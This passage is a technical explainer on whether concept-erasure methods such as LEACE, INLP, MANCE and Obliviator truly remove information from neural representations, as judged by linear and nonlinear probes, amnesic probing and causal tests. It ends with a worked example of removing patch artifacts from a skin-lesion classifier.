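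A more likely reason is that the adversary has to learn while the encoder keeps changing to counter it, whereas the attacker can train on a fixed encoder for as long as needed. This may not be the full explanation, because restarting the adversary with new weights every few epochs didn't help, and neither did letting it train for a while before the encoder was updated.

Making the adversary larger had mixed results. Increasing its hidden units from 300 to 8,000 lowered the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, an adversary with 500 units lowered the attacker's accuracy from 57.3% to 54.3%, but one with 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. None of the larger adversaries helped hide race in the sentiment vectors from an attacker.

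Training against several adversaries at once worked somewhat better. The attacker scored 57.4% on race after training with two adversaries and 54.8% with five, the lowest figure for that task. With ten, the model could no longer learn the main task.

The differences were larger when race was correlated with sentiment in the training data, in an 80/20 split. The attacker was trained and tested on balanced tweets, so it couldn't score well just by recognizing sentiment. Its accuracy was 73.5% without adversarial training, 60.6% with the standard adversary, 63.8% to 69.4% with larger adversaries, and 58.6% with five adversaries. Using a stronger probe during removal therefore doesn't guarantee that a separate probe will recover less.

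Elazar and Goldberg also looked for the source of the leak. They combined the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the recurrent layer of a well-guarded one, and vice versa. The attacker reached 67.8% accuracy with the leaky recurrent layer, but only 59.3% with the leaky word vectors. Tweets whose race label attackers consistently got right contained rarer words than tweets on which attackers disagreed. These words may have appeared too seldom during adversarial training for it to remove the information they carried about race. A patch with an unusual colour or shape could survive an edit for the same reason.

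### Nonlinear probes after linear edits

A linear edit can leave information that a nonlinear probe can recover. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured how much. They took vectors from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and removed one of three concepts: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a biography, or whether a response was safe. For each of the 39 combinations of model and concept, they trained a new MLP with 128 hidden units on the edited vectors and subtracted the majority-class baseline from its accuracy.

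After LEACE, the MLP probe scored about 19 points above the baseline on average. After INLP, it scored about 14 to 16 points above, depending on the averaging method. Linear edits were already sufficient for sycophancy, which implies that after LEACE the probe averaged nearly 28 points above the baseline for gender and safety.

IGBP repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the vectors towards the probe's decision boundary. Even after this edit, a new MLP scored 9 to 12 points above the baseline.

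Some of this information was in the difference between the two groups' covariances. LEACE makes the groups' average vectors equal but lets their covariances differ. When Avitan and colleagues also projected out the two directions that contribute most to that difference, the MLP's average advantage fell by about half, from 18.6 to 8.9 points.

The toy example with four clusters is an extreme case because the only signal left after the first projection is a difference in covariance. Projecting out two more directions would remove that signal, but it would also delete x1 and x2, along with anything they encode about the lesion.

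MANCE follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe, but only in directions in which similar unedited vectors vary. Its strongest version starts by equalizing the averages and reducing the difference in covariance. It brought the MLP's accuracy to within half a point of the baseline in 35 of the 39 cases when it was allowed to lower accuracy by up to 10 points on a label it was supposed to preserve, such as profession when removing gender.

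This is weaker evidence of removal than it sounds. The probe used to test removal was an MLP, the same type of probe that MANCE's edits had targeted throughout its run. Avitan and colleagues also scored every step of each edit on the test set, then reported the permitted step whose score was closest to the baseline. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error is about one point, so this choice will favour steps where the probe did badly by chance.

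### Attackers against nonlinear erasers

Kernel erasers aim to stop nonlinear probes too, but Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues found that protection against one kernel doesn't carry over to others. Later methods try to make the groups overlap more generally. FaRM and its kernel version, KRaM, train a network to spread out the vectors that share a label. Saillenfest and Lemberger's density-matching projection, described earlier, uses a mixture of Gaussian kernels to measure the overlap.

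The comparison of these methods used BERT vectors of biographies and vectors of tweets. The probes were scikit-learn MLPs, and accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Edit | Gender | Profession | Race | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 75.8 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 73.9 |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions (15 for tweets) | 54.1 | 54.1 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
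| Density matching, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 | – | – |

Guessing gives 53.5% for gender and 50% for race. Density matching came closest for gender, but FaRM and KRaM did better on race.

The versions of density matching in the table apply LEACE first. Training makes the distributions only approximately equal, so their averages can still differ, and it struggled with strong linear signals. On word vectors, density matching alone left gender detectable with 57.3% accuracy while keeping 75 dimensions. Applying LEACE first reduced the accuracy to 51.8% while keeping 125 dimensions. An edit that targets nonlinear probes can evidently still fail against simple ones.

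Akbari and colleagues used stronger attackers to test their own method, Obliviator, and five earlier ones. For each edit, they trained an MLP with two hidden layers from three sets of starting weights and an RBF-kernel classifier with seven settings, then reported the highest of the ten accuracies. If all ten attackers performed at chance, choosing the highest accuracy should add less than a percentage point on test sets of several thousand examples.

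The earlier methods were INLP, FaRM, KRaM, kSAL (another kernel eraser) and AdS (another adversarial method). On vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned for the main task, even the best of them left the attackers 12 points above chance for race in the mention data, 13 for race in the sentiment data and 14 for gender in biographies. With the original BERT, the gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator reduced the attackers to chance, or close to it, in all six cases.

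Saillenfest and Lemberger had found that attackers could predict gender from the original BERT only about 3 points above chance after KRaM, compared with at least 8 points here. Stronger attackers may explain part of the difference, but each group also ran the removal methods itself and may have tuned them to keep different amounts of task information.

Akbari and colleagues found a more direct example of probes missing information that an eraser had left behind. They trained a simplified eraser, a single network with four hidden layers, and tried to recover gender from its output. Their MLPs did no better than chance, which on its own would have suggested complete removal, but an RBF-kernel classifier with a narrow kernel detected gender with about 80% accuracy. When they compressed the vectors into fewer dimensions, the MLPs matched that accuracy. They concluded that the MLPs had failed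 because they were hard to train on the original output.

Akbari and colleagues tried a deeper MLP, with five hidden layers, and several random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. These found less than the original ten attackers.

### Several probe families on one edited representation

Simai and colleagues used a five-layer MLP as their main probe for testing erasure. They argue that the scikit-learn MLP common in earlier work, with one hidden layer of 100 units, makes erasure look more effective than it is.

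The method trains an encoder to produce a vector independent of the concept, as measured by HSIC, and a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from this new vector and the concept label. If the reconstruction is good, the encoder must have kept nearly everything except the concept. The method needs no labels for the main task.

After this edit, they ran their three other probes on the BERT vectors, using several restarts or settings for each. The table shows how many percentage points each probe scored above the majority-class baseline.

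| Probe | Gender in biographies | Race, mention data | Race, sentiment data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer MLP | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| RBF kernel | 0.6 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.1 | 7.2 | −0.7 |

The nearest-neighbour probe found the most on the first two datasets and nothing on the third, where the MLP did best. The RBF-kernel probe found twice as much as the MLP in the mention data but only a third as much in the biographies. Simai and colleagues conclude that their main results don't depend on the choice of an MLP. That conclusion is fair for two datasets, where every probe stayed within about 3 points of the baseline. But in the mention data, the MLP alone would have missed more than half of what the nearest-neighbour probe found.

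The simplest explanation is that the edit left no smooth boundary between the groups but kept tweets by similar authors close together, which is all a nearest-neighbour probe needs. Whatever the cause, the ranking of the three probe families on one dataset does not reliably predict their ranking on another, so it is not safe to rely on a single family.

They also tested for independence without training any probe. They computed HSIC between the edited vectors and the concept on held-out examples and ran a permutation test with 500 shuffles. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size and counted how often the test rejected independence at the 5% level.

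| Vectors | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, either dataset | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Edited, mention data | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Edited, sentiment data | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the vectors were independent of race, about one test in 20 would reject independence, whatever the sample size. So race information remains in both datasets, although the edit reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67. In the sentiment data, none of the three probes had scored more than a point above the baseline. The test detected the remaining information even though the edit had been trained to minimize HSIC, the same measure the test uses.

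The engineer's test split has 3,860 benign photographs, which is between the two larger sample sizes. At that size, the test would miss a dependence this weak roughly half the time or more. With 1,000 photographs, the engineer would almost certainly conclude that the patch was gone.

An attacker who knows how an edit works can also try to undo it. Simai and colleagues tested this on edits that change the toxicity of a language model's output. One such edit, MiMiC, shifts and stretches the vectors of toxic text so that their average and covariance match those of non-toxic text. New probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy in the unedited vectors and 71.3% in the edited ones.

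The topic of the text alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so by that baseline MiMiC had removed everything it could without also removing the topic. But MiMiC's formula can be inverted, and when Simai and colleagues applied the inverse before training the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Projecting out v can't be inverted, since it maps many different vectors to the same vector. An engineer who edits the vectors with a learned network can't be sure that the edit is irreversible.

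### What it costs to approach chance

A removal method can always reduce the attacker to chance by destroying the vectors, so a leakage score means little without the accuracy on the main task. Removing the last few points of leakage often lowers main-task accuracy the most. When Saillenfest and Lemberger cut the projected biographies from 150 dimensions to 50, accuracy on gender fell by 1.8 points and accuracy on profession, the main task, fell by 11.4.

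Obliviator also lost a lot of task accuracy. Simai and colleagues compared it with their own method at settings where gender accuracy was about 56%, 2 points above the baseline. Accuracy on profession was 80.5% for the unedited vectors. It fell to 56% with Obliviator, or 61% if Obliviator could use the profession labels during the edit, and to about 74% with their own method. They ran each edit with five random seeds and reported the one with the best balance of task accuracy and leakage, so these figures may be slightly optimistic.

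Avitan and colleagues compared methods under a fixed limit on such damage. When accuracy on profession could fall by at most 5 points, Obliviator did not bring accuracy on gender down to chance in any of the 13 language models, while the strongest version of MANCE did so in 12. Averaged over all three concepts, Obliviator left 4 points. This average may be unreliable, because one summary in the paper puts Obliviator within the limit in all 39 cases and another in only 13. So whether Obliviator removes a concept depends on how much damage the user will accept.

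The loss in task accuracy also depends on how closely the concept is tied to the task. Akbari and colleagues varied this by resampling tweets, then ran Obliviator until an attacker could predict race with only 55% accuracy. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5% when race and sentiment were unrelated, and from 72.4% to 57.8% when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. Some loss is unavoidable in the second case because sentiment itself predicts race.

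### Probe tests on images

Avitan and colleagues also edited CLIP's vectors for celebrity photographs in CelebA, removing each of 40 facial attributes in turn. After LEACE, INLP or IGBP, their MLP scored 4 to 7 points above the majority-class baseline, a much smaller margin than on text.

That doesn't mean linear edits work better on images. For each attribute, the probe had only 1,200 training images and 300 test images, compared with 7,200 and 2,400 examples in the text experiments. Many of the attributes are also rare, so the baseline is high and accuracy has little room to rise above it. The high AUCs that He and colleagues found after LEACE on the same collection suggest more than a small leak, though they used other networks and measured AUC within classes of the main task.

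Facial attributes aren't artifacts. The closest evidence on artifacts is two results described earlier. After LEACE, probes could still detect chest tubes among X-rays that shared a diagnosis, and they could still detect the background among Waterbirds photographs of the same kind of bird.

Most of the evidence for methods designed to remove visual artifacts concerns the classifier's predictions. Anders and colleagues, who introduced P-ClArC, and Linhardt and colleagues, who pruned units, mainly compared accuracy on images with and without the artifact. Zheng and colleagues judged NeuronTune by accuracy on the group of images the classifier handles worst. Nauta and colleagues tested their retrained skin classifier by pasting patches into images. These are good tests of whether a classifier still relies on an artifact, but they don't show whether an attacker could still read the artifact from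 the representation.

Results on text suggest that a stronger probe can often still find an artifact after removal. For a yes-or-no artifact, P-ClArC and LEACE each remove a single direction. LEACE guarantees that linear probes can't recover the artifact, but nonlinear probes on language models still scored 19 points above the baseline. P-ClArC doesn't always provide even the linear guarantee. Pruning 20 units removes more directions, but the engineer chooses each unit by its own average activation and would miss a signal carried by how two units vary together. Debiasing by retraining usually made artifacts easier to extract from the language models that Mendelson and Belinkov tested.

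## Choosing the probe family by what will read the representation

No probe is the strongest possible, so an engineer needs a reason to stop at a particular family. One option is to choose a family that can stand in for whatever will read the hospital's edited vectors, such as the classifier's head, a new head that the hospital trains later, or a company that receives the vectors for research. The probe's score then estimates how well that reader could detect the artifact.

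*LEACE* (Belrose et al.) argues that if no classifier in a family V predicts a concept better than a constant does, the model can't use the concept, provided that V is expressive enough relative to the model. One way to make "expressive enough" precise is to call the reader g and require V to contain every predictor that applies g and then turns its output into a probability that there is a patch. If g's output were related to the patch, one of these predictors would beat the constant, so if none does, the output is unrelated.

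A family with only these predictors is very small. Its V-information about the patch is the mutual information between the patch and the reader's output:

I_V(X → Z) = I(g(X); Z)

If a head outputs only "benign" or "malignant", the engineer can use the diagnoses to calculate how much they reveal about the artifact, without training a probe. Nauta and colleagues measured their classifier's sensitivity with and without pasted patches. If half of the malignant lesions have a patch, those sensitivities imply that the original classifier's diagnosis gives 0.39 bits of information about whether a patch is present. Retraining the classifier on images with the patches painted over reduces this to 0.09 bits.

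### Four readers and their tests

If the hospital keeps the existing head unchanged, only that one known function will read the representation. The engineer can then run the head on photographs with and without a patch and compare the diagnoses.

A linear head that the hospital hasn't trained yet could have any weights, so the test has to cover all linear classifiers. Even after LEACE, the engineer should test with linear probes on new patients and check thresholds and AUC as well as log loss. If the new head will have four or more classes, its softmax outputs can also reveal information about the patch.

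If several layers follow the edit and the hospital leaves them unchanged, they too form one fixed function. If the hospital may retrain them, the probe family is every function those layers could learn. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* recommends a probe with the same architecture as the component it represents. For a version of VGG16's head with 512 inputs and two outputs, that means about 18.9 million parameters, far too many to train well from scratch on about 15,000 photographs. The engineer can start the probe from the head's current weights, as the hospital probably would.

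A linear probe is a poor substitute for these layers. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove coarse part-of-speech tags from one layer of BERT at a time and then trained new probes on the layers above. When they removed the tags from any of the first seven layers, the later layers made most of the information linearly readable again, and probes on those layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than on the unedited network.

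The last reader is an outside party who may use any method. Many patches in ISIC come from a study of children's moles, so anyone who detects a patch also learns something about the patient's likely age. No finite set of probes can cover every method this reader might use. The engineer can try several probe families, plant signals and test for independence, but can report only which attacks failed.

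| Reader | Test | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Existing head, kept fixed | Paste patches onto photographs and compare the diagnoses | Information that a different head could use |
| New linear head | Attack with linear probes on new patients | Some thresholds, leaks through softmax, and nonlinear signals |
| Remaining layers, if retrained | Attack with a probe of the same architecture | Functions that the hospital's training finds but the probe's doesn't |
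| Outside party | Attack with several families and test for independence | Methods that nobody tried, and signals too weak for the sample |

### Information that the reader ignores

A family that contains a fixed network also contains many other functions, and some of them may detect a patch that does not affect this network's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example. A network takes three numbers, i, j and k, computes the hidden values i + j, i + j + k, and k, and outputs the second. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first hidden value, even though changing that value would not affect the output.

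Ordinary training also produces unused information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, studied networks that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help these networks choose an answer. They trained others on equally many pairs from the full dataset, froze all the networks, and used an MLP to predict tense from the sentence vectors. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

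The table gives the probe's accuracy, in percent, for one of their four network designs. Chance is 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Number of the subject | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Number of the object | 76.11 | 75.48 |

Across all four designs, making a property useless lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Memorizing words can't explain why the drop was so small, because the words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test sets.

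Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but was again almost the same whether or not tense had varied. VGG16's convolutional layers were also pretrained on other images, so they may encode coloured patches regardless of what the head learned from the skin images.

In a further experiment with made-up strings of letters, the answer depended only on the first letters, and half of the strings had an irrelevant "c" inserted at random. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded it less well but were about as accurate on the main task. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure can be more meaningful than its success. This fits the argument from the reader, because the failure of a sufficiently expressive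 probe family rules out that the reader uses the information, while a success leaves open whether it does.

Even a nearly perfect probe score doesn't show that a network uses the information the probe detects. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that process both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes scored at least 0.999 at every layer of both. Changing the vectors along a single direction had the intended effect on behaviour in Chameleon-7B, but changing one direction or several had no selective effect in BAGEL. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about what a network uses, and confirming them by other means, such as interventions.

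### Deleting a property and watching the output

Amnesic probing, from Elazar and colleagues, is such an intervention. They used INLP to delete a property from BERT's last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. If the random deletions reduce accuracy as much, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property.

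BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority baseline) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
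| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe detected phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

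The result for grammatical relations is less clear than the drop from 94% to 7% suggests. INLP deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions was nearly as harmful. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* repeated the experiment with INLP and LEACE. Word accuracy after each removal, in percent, was as follows:

| Property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
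|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are not evidence that BERT uses those two. LEACE did more damage than random deletion every time, but the drop for grammatical relations was only 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. The removal method therefore affects whether BERT seems to depend heavily on a property. LEACE could also understate the dependence, because it leaves nonlinear traces that the network might use.

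If amnesic probing finds no effect, either the network doesn't use the property or the edit didn't remove the part the network uses. For the skin classifier, Nauta and colleagues have already shown that patches change the diagnosis. So if the engineer's edit hardly changes the diagnoses of patched photographs, the edit has probably failed.

### A measure without a probe

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model's own output, so no probe has to be chosen. After "The kids", for example, the probabilities the model gives to "walk" and "walks" show whether it predicts a plural or a singular verb. The paper measures how much information about this choice the output still carries after the edit.

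Correlated features complicate this. In their example, a model produces only "goes" (70% of the time) and "walk" (30%), so knowing which verb comes next is enough to know whether it is singular or plural. Even after an edit deletes exactly the right direction, the vectors still identify the verb and therefore contain 0.88 bits about grammatical number.

Guerner and colleagues break this link by splitting each vector into the part that the edit deletes and the part it keeps. They combine the kept part of one vector with the deleted parts of randomly chosen others, and average the model's predictions over many combinations. Any information about number that remains in the average must come from the kept part through the model's own output layer. In the example, this remaining information is zero, as it should be for a correct edit.

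They applied this to LEACE on GPT-2 and Llama 2, using verb number in English, adjective gender in French, and opinions about four aspects of restaurants. On average, LEACE removed 64% of the information by this measure. For verb number, it removed 78% in GPT-2 and 76% in Llama 2. They couldn't tell whether the rest survived because correlated features had caused LEACE to err or because the models encode some of it nonlinearly.

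The method's recombined vectors may never occur in real text, so the model may respond to them in untypical ways. The method also requires outputs that express the concept, and a skin classifier has no output for patches. The classifier's nearest equivalent is the information its diagnosis reveals about the patch.

### Pasting patches onto test photographs

Guerner and colleagues also used CEBaB, a benchmark in which people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food. The change in a classifier's prediction after the rewrite serves as the correct answer, and is compared with the change after erasing the concept from the vectors. The two changes agreed poorly. For positive or negative sentiment, LEACE's error in the direction of the change was 0.77 with BERT and 1.00 with GPT-2, where 0 would be perfect. Editing the vectors is therefore a poor substitute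 for editing the input when the engineer can edit the input.

Photographs are easy to edit. The engineer takes photographs without patches from patients whose images were not used to edit the classifier, makes a copy of each with a patch pasted beside the lesion, and runs both versions through the edited classifier. The patches should vary in colour, size and position. Some copies should instead have a skin-coloured shape in the same place, to show whether covering part of the picture is enough to change the diagnosis.

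Sensitivity can stay the same even when individual diagnoses change, for example if a patch turns 20 correct diagnoses into wrong ones and 20 wrong ones into correct ones. The engineer should count changes in both directions and also report the average absolute change in predicted probability, which includes effects too small to move a prediction across the threshold.

This test can support a fairly precise claim with few images. If a patch changes none of 361 diagnoses, and every photograph shows a different patient, the true rate of change is below about 0.8% with 95% confidence. The test also supplies malignant lesions with patches, which ISIC lacks altogether. Delzer and Bender found that such cases, which break the usual link between artifact and class, were so scarce in their validation sets that they couldn't reliably choose between models or settings.

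Real patches may have shadows or colours that the pasted ones lack. Pasting also doesn't change the camera or the patient's skin or age, so the classifier could still identify photographs from the study of children's moles and classify them as benign. Above all, the result applies only to the head that the engineer tested.

### When the hospital changes the reader

Suppose the edited classifier passes this test, but a linear probe can still detect the patch. If the hospital later retrains the head on new photographs in which patches again appear mainly beside benign lesions, the new head could learn the old shortcut, because the representation still contains information about the patch and that information still predicts the label.

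Probes are better than behavioural tests at warning of this. Ravichander and colleagues, who otherwise criticize probing, grant that it can be informative when someone will reuse a representation for another task, because the information in the vectors then matters regardless of how it got there.

The engineer should therefore match the probe family to the most flexible head that the hospital realistically expects to use, and repeat the test when that expectation changes. Guarding against every possible head would be safer, but it would require a stronger edit, and stronger edits usually make the diagnosis less accurate. If the hospital can commit to keeping the head fixed, it may reasonably prefer an edit that leaves harmless traces of the artifact.

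### Causal tests need a capacity limit too

Many interventions also depend on a learned function, so they still require choosing a probe family. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that anyone who intervenes on what a probe has found must first decide whether to look at single neurons, linear directions or nonlinear patterns.

Sutter and colleagues showed how much this decision matters in causal abstraction. This method learns a map from activations to an algorithm's variables and tests the map by swapping activations between inputs.

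Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, the test can succeed for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text and digital images.
- Every layer gives different inputs different vectors.
- Every layer has some vector that leads to each possible output.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.
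- The network solves the task.

Roughly, since each vector identifies its input and every output is reachable, a complicated enough map can send each swap to a vector that produces the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. The experiments suggest that learning one is often feasible. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, linear maps did much worse at the third layer of a small trained network than at earlier layers, but nonlinear maps did almost perfectly at every layer. In an untrained network, the most complex maps reached over 80% agreement. For one language model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map agreed almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model began to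 learn the task at about 3,000 steps.

An engineer who tests the skin classifier by swapping the "patch part" of two vectors, instead of pasting patches, must choose how flexibly to define that part. With no limit on flexibility, the engineer would learn little about the classifier from a successful swap.

More encouragingly, they also found that simpler and simpler maps were enough to reach high agreement as training progressed. So the complexity a map or probe needs may be informative even when the best possible score isn't.

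### Plotting the score against capacity

The curves in *Pareto Probing* show this relationship. Pimentel and colleagues call a probe Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and they connect these probes to form a curve.

An engineer who publishes such a curve for the edited vectors could mark on it the capacity of the head expected to read them. A hospital that later adopts a more flexible head could check the curve at that higher capacity. Pimentel and colleagues also summarize each curve by the area under it, but they advise against publishing the area alone. The area alone would be especially misleading in a test of removal, because a curve that stays at chance for small probes and rises only for large ones can have a small area.

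The main objection is that complexity has no single measure, and the choice can change the conclusion. Pimentel and colleagues tried four. Two apply to linear probes, namely the rank of the weight matrix and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). The other two measure how well a probe memorizes shuffled labels, either with the sentences intact or with their words shuffled too. When they limited the nuclear norm, BERT did worse at every level of complexity than word vectors that ignore context at part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They thought this was partly because the word alone is usually enough to guess its tag. On the harder task of working out a sentence's full grammatical structure, BERT did much better than fastText, with an area of 0.57 in English compared with 0.40. They still call measuring a probe's complexity "a very open problem".

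The engineer can't place a nearest-neighbour probe on the curve without first deciding what capacity means. It has fewer parameters than any linear probe, but if it copies a single neighbour's label, it is as complex as a probe can be when measured by memorization.

Nested families avoid part of this problem. For example, any sensible measure of what a family can express will rank linear probes, MLPs with 10 hidden units and MLPs with 100 in the same order. A nearest-neighbour probe is not nested with these, so its result belongs beside the curve for these families, as a separate attack.

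### A worked report for the skin classifier

All numbers in this example are invented. The engineer has 12,000 photographs without patches, each from a different patient, and divides them into four sets:

- 4,000 to fit a LEACE edit, each both with and without a pasted patch. Using both versions cancels the differences between lesions, so the estimated effect of the patch is more precise.
- 5,000 to train the probes.
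- 1,000 to choose their settings.
- 2,000 to test them.

In the last three sets, a coin flip determines which photographs get a patch, so neither the diagnosis nor the hospital predicts the presence of a patch, and the baseline is 50%. The engineer also runs the classifier's existing three-layer head on the 361 malignant test photographs, each with and without a patch.

In the last column, every limit has 95% confidence.

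| Test | Before the edit | After the edit | What the result after the edit supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 98.6% | 50.9% | This probe is right at most 52.7% of the time on new patients |
| MLP probe, 100 hidden units | 99.1% | 58.0% | Patch information remains, and this probe is right at least 56.2% of the time |
| Nearest-neighbour probe | 91.4% | 55.1% | Patch information remains, and this probe is right at least 53.3% of the time |
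| Existing head, diagnoses changed by a patch | 250 of 361 | 3 of 361 | A patch of this kind changes at most 2.1% of this head's diagnoses of malignant lesions |

The MLP row proves that the patch is still in the representation, despite the linear row. Another linear classifier might also detect it, since logistic regression can miss a threshold that works. A better probe or more photographs might reveal a larger leak than the MLP's 58%, and the nearest-neighbour probe's lower score doesn't limit the leak because the MLP has already exceeded it. The success of these two probes doesn't show that the head uses the information they found.

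What the hospital should do depends on its plans. If it keeps the existing head, the last row is the relevant one, and it has to decide whether a patch may change up to 2.1% of malignant diagnoses. The engineer could report:

> With the current head, pasting a coloured patch beside a malignant lesion changed 3 of 361 diagnoses, compared with 250 before the edit. The internal features still contain information about patches, so retraining the head would require repeating this test.

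If the hospital wants to train a new linear head with two outputs, the linear row is encouraging, but the engineer should look for better thresholds and then test the finished head with pasted patches. If it wants to retrain all three layers, the MLP row is a warning that the new head could learn to use the patch again. The engineer should then test the vectors with a probe that has the same architecture as the head, and either strengthen the edit or make sure that patches are equally common in both classes of the new training data. If the hospital wants to give the vectors to a company, it can't promise that they don't reveal patches, because two simple probes have already detected them.
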